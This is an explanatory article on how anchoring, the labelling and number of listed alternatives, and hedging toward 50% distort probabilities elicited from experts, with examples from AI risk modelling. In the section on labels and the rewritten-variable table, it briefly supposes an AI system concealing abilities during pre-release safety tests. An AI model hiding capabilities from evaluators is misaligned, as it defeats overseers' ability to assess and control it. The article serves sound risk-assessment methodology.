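# Biases in structured expert elicitation of probabilities: anchoring, label framing and hedging toward 50%

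## What experts are asked for and how their answers go wrong

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. Risk analysts use it when past events are too few, or too unlike the event they are worried about, to provide a frequency. The method has a long history in nuclear safety and has spread to medicine, ecology and the study of terrorism. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups applied it to catastrophic risks from AI. Its weakness is that experts' answers can change with details that should be irrelevant, such as a number they read a minute earlier, the name of the event or the number of alternatives on the form. Many experts also give probabilities closer to 50% than they actually believe.

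AI risks mostly can't be estimated by counting past cases. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends expert elicitation because historical data on new AI capabilities and their failures are lacking. Regulators still want estimates. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "state of the art" methods of assessing systemic risk but, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out, does not define them.

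### Three questions about one catastrophe

Suppose an analyst wants the probability that an AI system causes a catastrophe in the next ten years (event B). Let A be the event that a developer deploys a highly capable AI system in the same period. The analyst splits the question into three parts, asking an expert how likely A is, how likely B is if A happens, and how likely B is if A does not happen. The expert answers 80%, 5% and 1%. The last answer need not be zero, because a weaker system, or one still inside a laboratory, might also cause a catastrophe.

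Now picture 1,000 possible futures. A developer deploys the system in 800 of them, and 5% of those, or 40, end in catastrophe. In the other 200 the figure is 1%, or 2. That makes 42 catastrophes in 1,000 futures:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A) = 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.01 = 4.2%

The conditional probability P(B|A), read "the probability of B given A", is the probability of B on the assumption that A has happened. It equals P(A and B) divided by P(A), here 0.04 / 0.80, or 5%. The order matters, because P(A|B), the probability that a developer had deployed the system given that a catastrophe occurred, is 40 out of 42, or about 95%.

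Splitting the question makes disagreements easier to find. Two experts may both reach 4%, one by thinking deployment nearly certain and fairly safe, the other by thinking it unlikely and dangerous, and a single number would hide the difference. But an expert can then answer the conditional question when the analyst wanted the unconditional one, or the reverse. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) records a case from a workshop on ransomware. The briefing sheet gave a payment rate of 30% and an average payment of $550,000 among victims who pay. The question asked for the average over all successful attacks, which on those figures is about $165,000. The human panel gave the average among victims who pay throughout, which was more than three times the correct amount.

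### Probability tables and Bayesian networks

The two answers about B form a small conditional probability table, in which each row gives the probability of B for one state of the variable that influences it. If the analyst adds a second influence, T, for whether outside evaluators test the system, the table has four rows. The figures below are invented, and chosen so that they average back to 5% and 1% if the probability of testing is 50%.

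| Developer deploys the system (A) | Outside evaluators test it (T) | P(B) | P(not B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 2% | 98% |
| Yes | No | 8% | 92% |
| No | Yes | 0.5% | 99.5% |
| No | No | 1.5% | 98.5% |

Experts don't have to be asked for the last column, since each row must add up to 100%. Each additional yes-or-no influence doubles the number of rows, so a yes-or-no variable with n such influences, called its parents, requires 2ⁿ judgements, or 1,024 for ten parents. *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) gives the general rule, which is to multiply together the numbers of states of all the parents, then multiply by one less than the number of states of the variable. A variable with five levels of severity and three parents of three states each thus requires 27 × 4 = 108 judgements.

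A Bayesian network joins such tables together in a diagram of variables and arrows, without loops. Each variable has a table of probabilities conditional on the variables that point to it, so leaving out arrows reduces the number of probabilities needed. Drury and colleagues draw a network of five variables in which two point to a third, and the third points to the remaining two. If all five are yes-or-no variables, the tables take 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 10 numbers, whereas a full list of probabilities for every combination would take 31. Each missing arrow is an assumption of independence, and the network is only as sound as those assumptions. The simplest network is a chain. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) quotes one from earlier work on AI, which multiplies the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone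 misuses it given that it exists, and the probability of harm given misuse.

Even with the savings, the work can be enormous. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1999) describes a network for choosing treatments for cancer of the oesophagus, with more than 70 uncertain variables and almost 3,000 required probabilities. Dutch patient records were too sparse and the medical literature yielded hardly anything usable, so two oncologists had to supply the numbers. Standard methods failed for over a year. The team then wrote each question as a short text about a patient, beside a scale marked with both words and percentages, and the oncologists answered 150 to 200 questions an hour, or one every 18 to 24 seconds.

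Such dependence on judgement is common. Drury and colleagues cite a review of Bayesian networks for environmental risk in which 18 of 69 models relied on expert judgement without learning from data, and another 41 used both. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends the networks for AI partly because they do not require a history of catastrophic failures. The calculations can be done without that history, but errors in the experts' judgements then pass into the result with no data to offset them.

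### Calibration, coherence and log-odds

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated expert gives a 70% probability to each of a hundred events, about seventy of them should happen. Whether or not a catastrophe happens, that single outcome can't show whether an expert was right to give it a 5% probability.

A set of probabilities is coherent if it follows the rules of probability. The expert who answered 80%, 5% and 1% would be incoherent if she also put P(B) at 10%, because P(B) is a weighted average of the two conditional answers and has to lie between 1% and 5%. Any three numbers between 0 and 1 would be coherent answers to the original three questions, so an analyst who wants to catch a contradiction has to ask at least one question more than the model requires. Coherent answers can still be poorly calibrated.

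The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). On this scale 50% is zero, 5% is about −2.9, 95% is about +2.9, and 0% and 100% are at minus and plus infinity. The scale is useful for rare events because percentage points understate how far apart small probabilities are. Moving from 50% to 54% is a step of 0.16 in log-odds. Moving from 1% to 5% is also a change of four percentage points, but it multiplies the expected number of catastrophes by five and is a step of 1.65 in log-odds, about ten times as large.

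### How the answers shift

The expert who would say 5% for P(B|A) might say 8% if her briefing notes mentioned an earlier survey with an answer of 20%. The computed P(B) would then rise from 4.2% to 6.6%, although the survey may have told her nothing new about AI. This movement of an estimate toward a number seen beforehand is called anchoring. If the survey did carry information, some movement would be reasonable, which is one reason anchoring is hard to diagnose from a single answer. The number can also come from the question itself. O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, reports asking people on his training courses for the probability that a census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities on average for both questions. His participants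 were not a random sample, but the pattern held across ten courses with one reversal.

The wording of the alternatives can also bias answers. An analyst could call B "AI catastrophe" on one form and "severe failure of oversight" on another, with the same definition on both. Any systematic difference between the answers would then be label framing, the effect of an event's name on the probability people give it. Listing more alternatives for one outcome than for another has a similar effect. If the form offers "cyber catastrophe", "biological catastrophe", "other catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", an expert who spreads probability evenly over the four lines gives catastrophe 75%, whereas an even split on a yes-or-no form gives it 50%. Few experts would split probability exactly evenly, but O'Hagan describes stated probabilities as a compromise between an even split and what people actually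 believe.

The even split, called the default, is 50% for a yes-or-no question and 20% for each of five categories, as in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where experts distributed 100 points over five levels of severity. Suppose that our expert's three answers each move a tenth of the way toward 50%. Then r = (1−α)θ + αd with α = 0.1, where θ is the probability she holds, r is the one she reports and d is the default. Her 80%, 5% and 1% become 77%, 9.5% and 5.9%. None of these looks strange, and together they are coherent, but the probability of catastrophe computed from them is 8.7%, more than twice what she believes.

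### The belief and the report of it

A completed form doesn't show whether a bias changed the expert's belief (θ) or only her report (r). An anchor typically changes the belief. For example, an expert who has read "20%" sincerely thinks 8% is about right and would bet accordingly. Caution changes only the report, so an expert may still believe 5% but write 10% because she fears the consequences of a confident mistake. O'Hagan notes that experts with this fear may give wider ranges than their knowledge justifies.

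Experts who misread the scale also report a probability different from the one they believe, even when they have nothing to fear. In the cancer project, van der Gaag and colleagues had placed the word "improbable" near 15% on their scale, based on earlier tests with other people. The oncologists hardly ever say "impossible", least of all to patients, and used "improbable" for chances of 5% or less. An analyst who had only the word would have recorded a probability three times too high. The scale also had numbers, so the oncologists could show what they meant.

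An analyst who sees 9.5% on a form cannot tell whether the expert believes the probability is 9.5%, perhaps because of anchoring, or believes it is 5% and hedged toward 50%. The two errors need different remedies. A promise of anonymity should reduce hedging, but it should not help an anchored expert, who is already reporting what she believes.

### Why conditional questions about new events are exposed

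An actuary can compare a flood model with flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk models can't be checked this way, because the catastrophes in question have not happened and waiting for them would defeat the model's purpose. For the same reason, experts can't learn from feedback to answer P(B|A) well, and an analyst can only measure their calibration on other questions and hope that it carries over. Van der Gaag and colleagues were able to compare the cancer network's predictions with the records of 155 patients, and the predicted stage of the disease matched the recorded one in 61% of them. For some topics, the difficulty may be more basic than a lack of feedback. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (Morgan, 2014) separates topics on which experts have a basis for informed prediction from those on which they do not.

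The expert must also imagine the condition. O'Hagan considers conditional judgements appreciably harder than judgements about a single quantity, and adds that there is essentially no research on which forms of such questions people answer most reliably. The oncologists had treated cancer patients for years, and still could not picture a hundred patients with one particular combination of tumour features. An expert on AI has to picture a system that no one has built, deployed by a developer whose precautions are unknown, and then answer again as if the deployment had never happened. When experts have so little else to go on, the numbers, labels and convenient midpoint on the form influence their answers more.

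Experts' questions can also be repetitive. A table of 16 rows means 16 questions that differ by a word or two. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes odd answers from two experts who estimated how much AI would help ransomware attackers. One gave identical estimates for every benchmark task under the same risk factor, although harder tasks otherwise went with larger effects. The other seems to have overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. The first expert may have thought the tasks made no difference, but fatigue or copying the previous answer would produce the same pattern.

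### The steps of an elicitation

Published protocols differ in detail but follow a common order, and at each step distortion can enter or an analyst can catch it.

1. Word the questions. The analyst defines each event so that all the experts read it alike, and settles the names and the list of alternatives.
2. Ask for the numbers. Experts review the evidence, practise on a trial question and give their first answers privately.
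3. Discuss. Experts compare reasons and may revise, either face to face or through anonymous rounds, as in the Delphi method.
4. Test the answers for incoherence and for signs of anchoring, framing or hedging.
5. Correct them where the tests justify it, and keep the originals.
6. Compute the result by combining the experts and running their numbers through the table or network.
7. Report the result together with the wording, the individual answers and the reasons for any change. O'Hagan gives an example of what happens otherwise, from a British workshop that he ran himself on long-term illness among the very old. The group settled on 20% for one outcome, though only one of the five experts had privately gone below 25%. He had questioned the figure and the experts had defended it, but the written record mentioned neither, so a reader could not know whether the number was defensible.

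## Naming the variables and listing the alternatives

Before the experts answer, the analyst has to name each variable and its possible states, and decide how many alternatives to list on the form. The analyst can't avoid these choices, and either one can change the experts' answers even when the event in question stays the same.

### How the length of the list matters

Psychologists call the effect of the number of alternatives "partition dependence" because a list of alternatives partitions the possibilities. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, suggest that people start from an even split over whatever alternatives they see, then adjust too little toward what they believe.

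The expert in the earlier example believed 5% and reported 9.5% on a yes-or-no form, because a tenth of her answer came from the default. With the same belief and the same pull toward the default, she would report a total of 12% for catastrophe on the form with three kinds of catastrophe and one line for "no catastrophe". She would report 6.5% if catastrophe were the worst of five levels of severity, as on some AI surveys. The highest of these figures is nearly twice the lowest.

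Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, produced the effect without a printed list, by rewording a question. They asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week. Either it will be or it won't, so the default is 50%. They asked others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which brings seven days to mind, so the default is one in seven, or about 14%.

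Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, report the original results before repeating the experiments. In the first original study, 94 people answered the Sunday question and two similar ones, about a sports league and a share price. When the wording suggested a full list, 49% of answers matched an even split over that list, compared with 19% under the two-way wording. Answers of one half were less common under the full-list wording (8%) than under the two-way wording (19%).

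To rule out the possibility that the full-list wording makes any event sound less likely, Fox and Rottenstreich asked 42 people how likely it was that the warmest day of the next week would fall on a weekday. Counting days gives five in seven, or 71%, which is above the two-way default of 50%. The average answer was 61% under the two-way wording and 72% under the full-list wording.

The effect also appeared when people had some evidence. Participants learned that a company would offer jobs to 10 of its 100 applicants, and read part of a recommendation letter that described one of them as cheerful, bright and hardworking, but somewhat set in her ways. The median probability that she would get an offer was 40% under the two-way wording and 23% when the question brought the whole pool of applicants to mind. The second default, 10%, is also the actual rate of offers, so in this case the longer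 list led people toward useful information that they could neglect with the shorter one.

Across five studies, Fox and Clemen found partition dependence for both separate events and continuous quantities. The bias shrank with knowledge of the topic, but even top experts in decision analysis, who elicit and use probabilities for a living, were susceptible. Familiarity with the method is evidently not enough to prevent the bias. It is also doubtful how much knowledge of AI protects a panel judging a catastrophe that none of its members has seen.

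### A weaker effect in a larger sample

Ding and Feldman ran their replication as a registered report, so reviewers approved the method before the data were collected. They recruited 603 American adults online and randomly assigned each person to one wording for all the questions. They had to update some details. For example, they replaced General Motors with IBM in the share-price question because General Motors had left the Dow Jones index of thirty large companies.

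| Event | Default: two-way / full list | Mean answer: two-way / full list |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 50% / 14% | 31.9% / 26.7% |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse league | 50% / 14% | 27.7% / 25.1% |
| IBM's share price rises most of thirty | 50% / 3% | 19.8% / 18.0% |
| The warmest day falls on a weekday | 50% / 71% | 56.8% / 66.9% |
| The applicant gets a job offer | 50% / 10% | 59.9% / 47.5% |

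All five differences go in the expected direction, but most are smaller than in the original. The IBM difference could easily be due to chance, and the lacrosse difference was statistically significant in a rank-based test but not in a comparison of means. Ding and Feldman called the replication mostly successful.

If everyone had answered with the default, the two means for Sunday would have been 36 points apart, but they were 5 points apart. The gap was 12 points out of a possible 40 for the job applicant and 10 out of a possible 21 for the weekday. An analyst estimating the pull weight from two such wordings therefore can't assume that an estimate from one question applies to another.

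The gaps are small partly because people don't have to follow the wording. Of those who got the two-way version of the Sunday question, a third still answered within five percentage points of one in seven, and only a fifth answered near 50%. Experts may also bring their own list of possibilities to a form, in which case an analyst who infers their default from the number of options listed will get it wrong.

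The original experiments also let people choose between a certain $10 and a bet that paid $50 if a named company's share price rose most in the index. Under the two-way wording 23% chose the bet, compared with 11% under the full-list wording. In the replication the figures were 21% and 24%, so the effect disappeared. Ding and Feldman suggest that financial questions may work differently, but they had also dropped the real payments that some of the original participants received. The order of questions may also matter. Among people who saw the IBM probability question first, the mean estimates were 22% and 14%, while the rest showed no difference between wordings. The estimate for the first group was imprecise, and Ding and Feldman concluded that any effect of order was probably very small.

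Each participant also gave the probability that the event would not happen. The same partition effects appeared in these answers, and the two probabilities added up to roughly 100% for every question and wording except the full-list version of the IBM question, where they came to about 93.5%. On the Sunday question, the group with the two-way wording averaged 31.9% for "happens" and 66.2% for "does not happen", while the other group averaged 26.7% and 71.0%. Each pair adds up to about 98%, so both groups would pass a coherence check on an elicitation form, even though their estimates differ by about 5 percentage points. Participants gave the two answers in succession, so some may have subtracted the first from 100.

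### Named parts and the unnamed remainder

Listing more alternatives changes the default, but it also changes what people think about. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of one event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which is the strength of the evidence a person can find for it. The judged probability of A rather than its opposite is its share of the total:

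P(A, not A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(not A))

Support tends to grow when a description becomes more detailed. *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment* (Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, 1997) gives the example of "homicide" and "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger". Both cover exactly the same deaths, but the second generally has at least as much support as the first. When the two parts are judged separately, their combined support is generally at least as great as that of the second description. Breaking a description into parts like this is called unpacking. Unpacking A tends to raise its judged probability, and unpacking "not A" tends to lower the judged probability of A.

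People usually underestimate the probability of "not A" because it names no specific alternatives. Suppose a student majors in economics, political science, psychology or sociology, and the evidence supports each equally, with a support of 1. "Not economics" should then have a support of 3, which would make the probability of economics 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. If people give "not economics" only half the support they would give the other three subjects by name, the answer becomes 1/(1 + 1.5), or 40%. Someone who judges each subject this way will give four probabilities that add up to 160%. When Koehler and colleagues asked 115 people such questions, all but seven gave totals above 100%.

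The totals were higher when the evidence fitted every alternative. Learning that the student had taken statistics, which suits all four majors, put the total further above 100% than learning that they had taken modern physics. Something similar could happen on an AI panel that assumes a catastrophe has occurred and judges separately how likely it is that the cause was a cyberattack, a biological attack or something else. A briefing on how capable AI systems have become would support each of these, and could push the total further above 100%.

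Doctors make the same error. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. These outcomes are mutually exclusive, but their probabilities added up to 164%. Each group also overestimated the probability of its outcome compared with the frequency reported in the medical literature.

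A form that forces the answers to add up to 100% prevents that excess, but the answers still depend on which alternatives the form lists. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a case of abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had a longer form that listed three more diagnoses, all of which belonged under "none of the above" on the short form. Doctors with the short form gave "none of the above" 50%. Those with the long form gave the same set of possibilities 69%, and gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% on the short form.

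The effect can be large even among people who assess evidence professionally. *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003) reports an experiment with experienced staff of large accounting firms, in which splitting one hypothesis about a client into four equivalent ones more than doubled its judged likelihood. Unpacking can also lower an event's judged probability if the analyst names only far-fetched examples.

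### Branches missing from fault trees

Engineers encountered the problem in fault trees, diagrams that divide the ways a system can fail into branches and sub-branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people different versions of a tree for why a car fails to start. People were quite insensitive to what the tree left out. They also judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches, but extra detail within the tree made little difference. Experts reviewing an AI risk model may therefore think it nearly complete when it omits a route to catastrophe, even if the form has a line for "all other causes".

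Researchers disagree about why people assign too little probability to the last line. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested whether people fail to think of the missing causes, are unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or assume the tree's author included everything important. They found that biased recall is a broad threat to such estimates and that ambiguity sometimes adds to it. Fox and Clemen accept that such explanations may play a part but show that they can't fully account for partition dependence. The Sunday question illustrates their position, because people answering it already know the other days of the week.

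The Stanford result fits both accounts. The longer form reminded doctors of appendicitis, but it also raised the default for the remainder from one in three to four in six. If experts forget causes, a good discussion of the missing ones before they answer should help, and the resulting increase may be an improvement. If they spread probability over the lines on the form, the discussion won't help much and the analyst has to examine the list itself. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking up broad categories and comparing possibilities at similar levels of detail. That is sensible for both problems, but it doesn't produce a neutral list, since splitting "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" into three parts each still leaves catastrophe with a default of 50%.

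It is better to base the list of alternatives on the distinctions that the model or decision needs than on the answer the list will give. An analyst could, for example, lower the default probability of a harmful outcome by listing ten harmless ones beside it. Eliciting the probabilities again with a second list shows how much the answers depend on the alternatives listed.

### Labels that do more than identify

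A label should let an expert recognise the event without telling her anything else about it. "Unsafe system" is a poor label because it includes a value judgment. An expert has to decide how much danger is acceptable before she can say how likely the state is, and two experts with the same expectations about the system may set different limits.

The word "deceptive" implies a cause. Suppose the form defines a "deceptive system" as any system that performs worse in a safety test than it can in use. Such a system might be concealing an ability, but the testers might also have given it poor instructions. An expert who doubts that AI systems have intentions could give "deceptive system" a low probability even if she thinks the defined event is quite likely. A colleague who has just read about a case of deception could give a higher answer because of the word. A loaded label may push experts in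 different directions, which makes its effect harder to spot in an average.

The other common fault is to name one state and group the rest as "other" or "not A". For example, if the options are "loss of control" and "other", the first label brings a story to mind, while "other" covers successful oversight, a cancelled project and a system too weak to need controlling without listing them. Support theory predicts that experts will give "other" too little probability.

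Asking about one outcome instead of its opposite doesn't seem to bias estimates when both have clear names. Redelmeier and colleagues asked half of 149 medical students for the probability that the heart attack patient would survive his hospital stay, and the other half for the probability that he would die during it. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. Each student answered only one question, so none could have got the second answer by subtracting the first from 100%. The result also counts against the idea that people overestimate the probability of whatever they are asked about, since the sum would then have been well over 100%.

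But every medical student understands "survive" and "die" in the same way, so the result doesn't show that "safe" and "unsafe" would be equally harmless on an AI panel. The doctors' neglect of unnamed diagnoses also doesn't show how far the word "deceptive" would move an answer. Experts can interpret a question differently when it uses these labels, which is reason enough to replace them even if the average bias turned out to be small.

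Names can also influence what people do with a probability. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with a fever and headache to 148 medical students. When the description mentioned sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses, 20% would have ordered a brain scan. When it gave the same symptoms but also named four more serious possibilities, 32% would have.

### Counting what the condition leaves

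To answer a conditional question, the expert also has to remove the possibilities that the condition rules out. Fox and Levav (2004), in *Partition–Edit–Count*, argue that people commonly divide the possibilities into cases that seem equally likely, cross out those that the condition excludes, and count what remains. This method works only if the remaining cases really are equally likely.

In one experiment, a dealer shuffled five cards, one of them an ace, gave two to the participant and kept three. He looked at his own cards and, depending on the version, turned up zero, one or two that were not the ace. The chance that he held the ace was 3/5 in every version, since he always had at least two other cards to show. Participants' median answers were 60%, 50% and 33% respectively, because they crossed out the visible cards and counted the rest. In a second experiment, the dealer either turned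 two cards up or pointed to them and said that neither was the ace. Both actions gave the same information, but only 8% of participants answered correctly when he turned the cards over, compared with 26% when he pointed.

Fox and Levav then tested business students who had recently studied conditional probability. The students read that the US drug regulator was about to report on three cancer drugs, A, B and C, and that a laboratory had already found A better than C. They were asked how likely A was to be the most effective of the three. Most people cross out C and answer one half. The correct answer is two thirds, because A comes before C in three of the six possible rankings (ABC, ACB and BAC) and is first in two of them. When the question was about which drug was "most effective", 10% of the students answered correctly. When it was about the ranking of all three, 23% did, but the difference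 narrowly missed the usual level of statistical significance. The result was clearer for a similar puzzle about pairs of managers in three companies, which 9% answered correctly when the wording directed attention to the companies and 43% when it directed attention to the individual managers.

About one student in nine answered the drug question with one third, which is the probability before anyone has heard from the laboratory. They seem to have ignored the condition, much as the ransomware panel in the previous section answered for the wrong group of victims. Formal training didn't prevent mistakes. None of the students who reported an explicit calculation in their written explanations had reached the correct result.

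Puzzles with symmetrical cases are unlike expert judgement, so the last experiment gave people relevant information about two baseball games between the Los Angeles Dodgers, who had won 65 games and lost 54, and the New York Mets, who had won 54 and lost 65. One group assumed that the Dodgers would win at least one game and judged the probability that they would win both. The other group judged the same probability, assuming that the Dodgers would not lose both Saturday's game and Sunday's game. The two assumptions are equivalent, but the second makes it easier to see that three cases remain, only one of which is a double win. In the first group, 70% of people gave answers from 50% to 75%, compared with 44% in the second.

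Those answers look high under either wording. If the Dodgers have the same chance p of winning each game, and the games are independent, the correct answer is p/(2 − p). Their season record puts p at about 55%, which makes the answer 38%. Even an answer of 50% would require a two-in-three chance of winning each game. Home advantage, a weaker opponent and some link between the two results would all raise the answer, but it is hard to believe they would raise it that far.

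Questions about safeguards on an AI system have the same structure. An expert who is asked "If at least one of two safeguards fails, how likely is it that both fail?" thinks of the other safeguard as either failing or holding, and starts from 50%. Listing the three remaining cases (only the first fails, only the second fails, or both fail) lowers the starting point to 33%. If each safeguard independently fails 10% of the time, the correct answer is about 5%, so both starting points are far too high. The analyst would do better to ask how likely the first safeguard is to fail, and then how likely the second is to fail if the first has failed. Each question has only one unknown, and the second makes the expert consider whether the failures are connected.

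### Asking for a range

An expert who isn't sure how to divide the possibilities might prefer to give a range, such as 2% to 15%, which in principle would let her avoid committing to any one default. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009) tested this in two studies with people untrained in the subject, and their lower and upper limits still depended on the partition. However, when the wording suggested one partition and the facts of the problem called for another, some participants widened their range to cover both.

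A range therefore doesn't remove the bias, but an unusually wide one may mean the question was badly constructed. The analyst can ask the expert which outcomes she had in mind at each end. If she was thinking of two outcomes when she gave the top of the range and five when she gave the bottom, a clearer list of outcomes might narrow it, but more evidence about AI won't.

### Rewriting one variable

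Suppose an analyst building a network for AI risk wants a variable for dangerous abilities that pre-release testing misses. Her first draft has almost every fault described above.

| | First draft | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Deceptive AI | Difference between first and second test |
| Question | How likely is it that a deployed system is deceptive? | Assume that a developer deploys the system, and that a second team repeats the pre-release test of dangerous tasks within six months. How likely is each result? |
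| States | Unsafe; Other | The system completes at least one task that it failed before release; the system completes no task that it failed before release |

The new name drops "deceptive" because a system can fail the first test for other reasons, such as unsuitable tools or bad luck. If the cause matters to the model, the analyst can add it as a separate variable and ask how likely deception is, given that the two tests disagree. All the experts are now judging the same event, but it is narrower than deception in general because a system might fool both teams, and the analyst has to say so in her report.

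The label "unsafe" is dropped because other variables in the network account for harm. Whether an undetected ability leads to a catastrophe depends on who has access to the system and what safeguards surround it, and those are separate variables. An expert who allowed for harm when estimating the probability of "unsafe" would in effect count it twice.

The rewritten question replaces "Other" with a description as detailed as the one for the state beside it. In the draft, "Other" could have meant an honest system, a harmless one or one that nobody had retested. The rewritten question assumes a second test, which rules out the last meaning and lets two states cover every result. Stating both assumptions at the start also makes experts less likely to answer for all systems, deployed or not.

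The rewrite still has a default of 50%, and no wording will remove it. The analyst can give half the panel a version with three states, in which the system completes none, one, or more than one of the tasks it had failed. The default for "at least one" is then 67%. If a tenth of each answer comes from the default, the combined probability of "one" and "more than one" will be less than two points higher than on the two-state form, too little to notice in a small panel. If three tenths comes from the default, the difference will be five points.

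## The numbers experts see before they answer

Even when the labels are neutral and the alternatives sensible, an expert sees other numbers before she writes down her own, such as a worked example in the instructions, a base rate in the briefing, or her answer to the previous question. Any of these can act as an anchor. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration in 1974, using a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated it. The typical estimate was 25% among those who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65.

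The wheel numbers were 55 points apart and the answers were 20 points apart, or 36% as far. This ratio is a convenient measure of how strongly an anchor affects answers, and it varies a great deal. In a later experiment, some people considered whether Gandhi died before or after the age of 9, and others considered the same question for 140. Their average guesses at his age at death were 50 and 67, a gap only 13% as large as the one between the two absurd anchors.

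People also supply their own anchors. Tversky and Kahneman gave participants five seconds to multiply the numbers from one to eight, which gives 40,320. The median answer was 512 when the problem began 1 × 2 × 3 and 2,250 when it began 8 × 7 × 6, apparently because people worked out the first few steps and guessed the rest. An expert with a 16-row table may likewise think hard about one row and adjust that answer for the other fifteen.

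### Why a number pulls, and what would stop it

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor and stop too soon, at the first value that seems plausible. If so, effort, payment for accuracy and knowing which way to adjust should all reduce the bias. They do seem to help when people have produced the starting point themselves, but payment has helped much less when someone else supplied it. Insufficient adjustment also doesn't easily explain why plausible anchors affect answers, since people would have no reason to move away from them.

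A rival account attributes the bias to memory. An expert who considers whether the probability of catastrophe could be 20% thinks of reasons why it might be that high, and those reasons are still in her mind when she gives her own estimate. On this account, thinking harder about the same reasons won't help, but looking for reasons why the anchor is wrong should. Instructions to "consider the opposite" do have the most reliable record of the remedies psychologists have tried. Sending out the briefing early is unlikely to help, because in one set of experiments the effect was about as large after a week's delay.

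The anchor may instead distort how the expert uses the probability scale without changing her belief. After reading about one-in-ten-million events, she may feel that 1% is a large probability and choose a smaller number to express the same opinion. In the notation used earlier, r changes but θ does not. Arguments against the anchor would then be useless, but the effect should disappear if she ranks the event among others or chooses between bets.

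All three processes could operate in one answer, and a simple warning is not enough to stop them. In one experiment, researchers told people that a number would contaminate their estimates of how many doctors were in the local phone book, and asked them to correct for it. The people who were warned still gave higher estimates than people who had seen no number.

Some apparent anchoring may come from people taking the number as a hint. Dan Ariely, a behavioural economist, had an audience write down the last two digits of their social security numbers, consider paying that many dollars for items such as wine and computer equipment, and then bid. People with higher digits bid 60% to 120% more, and quite a few said that the digits were informative. A few later studies used a die or a random-number button instead and found no anchoring. Though limited, this evidence is a reason for care in choosing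 the numbers in a briefing. They are never visibly random, and an expert reasonably assumes that the analyst included them because they matter.

### Experts in their own field

Researchers have reported anchoring in criminal sentencing, salary negotiations and forecasting, as well as in quiz questions. Good information only partly protects against it. In one study of a business forecast, analytical software reduced the influence of a spurious anchor but not that of a plausible one, which is the kind a risk analyst gives experts.

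AI researchers are also sensitive to the numbers in a question. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked them about future events in two ways. One version fixed the probability at 10%, 50% or 90% and asked for the year, while the other fixed the period at 10, 25 or 50 years and asked for the probability. A researcher with a settled view would give answers that fit a single curve under both versions, but the version made a difference in every prediction question and in the pilot studies. Anchoring on the supplied years or percentages is one of several possible causes. The paper averaged the two versions, which is a reasonable compromise but doesn't show which was less biased.

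Murray and colleagues tried a more direct test on a cybersecurity expert who was reviewing their model of a ransomware attack. They warned him that the scenario might contain false values, then falsified three of the twelve probabilities he had to review, along with the written reasons for them.

| Step of the attack | Team's own estimate | Number he saw | His response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | "Probably a little high"; suggested 60% |
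| Gaining higher access rights | 70% | 90% | A little high; gave no number |
| Collecting files to use for extortion | 90% | 25% | Did not expect this step to be much of an obstacle |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the review process works, because the reviewer objected to all three false numbers and each time leaned toward their original. He clearly didn't just approve what he was shown, but the test is weaker evidence of how far an anchor pulls. He answered 60% when the original figure was 50% and the false one was 85%. Either he believed 60% all along or the 85% pulled him up from something lower. Finding out would require showing other reviewers the original 50%. He was also warned that some of the numbers were fake, which ordinary reviewers are not.

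Small remaining biases matter when the model multiplies the probabilities. The team's own figures for the first two steps, 50% and 70%, multiply to 35%. If the team had accepted his 60% and taken "a little high" as a reason to cut 90% to 85%, the product would have been 51%.

### Where the numbers come from

An ordinary elicitation can supply at least five kinds of anchor:

- Example probabilities in the instructions or the practice questions. The analyst includes them to show how to use the scale, and they also suggest what size of answer is normal.
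- A stated baseline, such as how often an attack succeeds without AI. Experts who are estimating a change from the baseline can't do without it.
- Earlier forecasts in the briefing. These are partly evidence and partly other people's guesses about the same unknown.
- The answer to the previous question, especially in a long table.
- Other experts' answers, which most protocols reveal on purpose after the first round.

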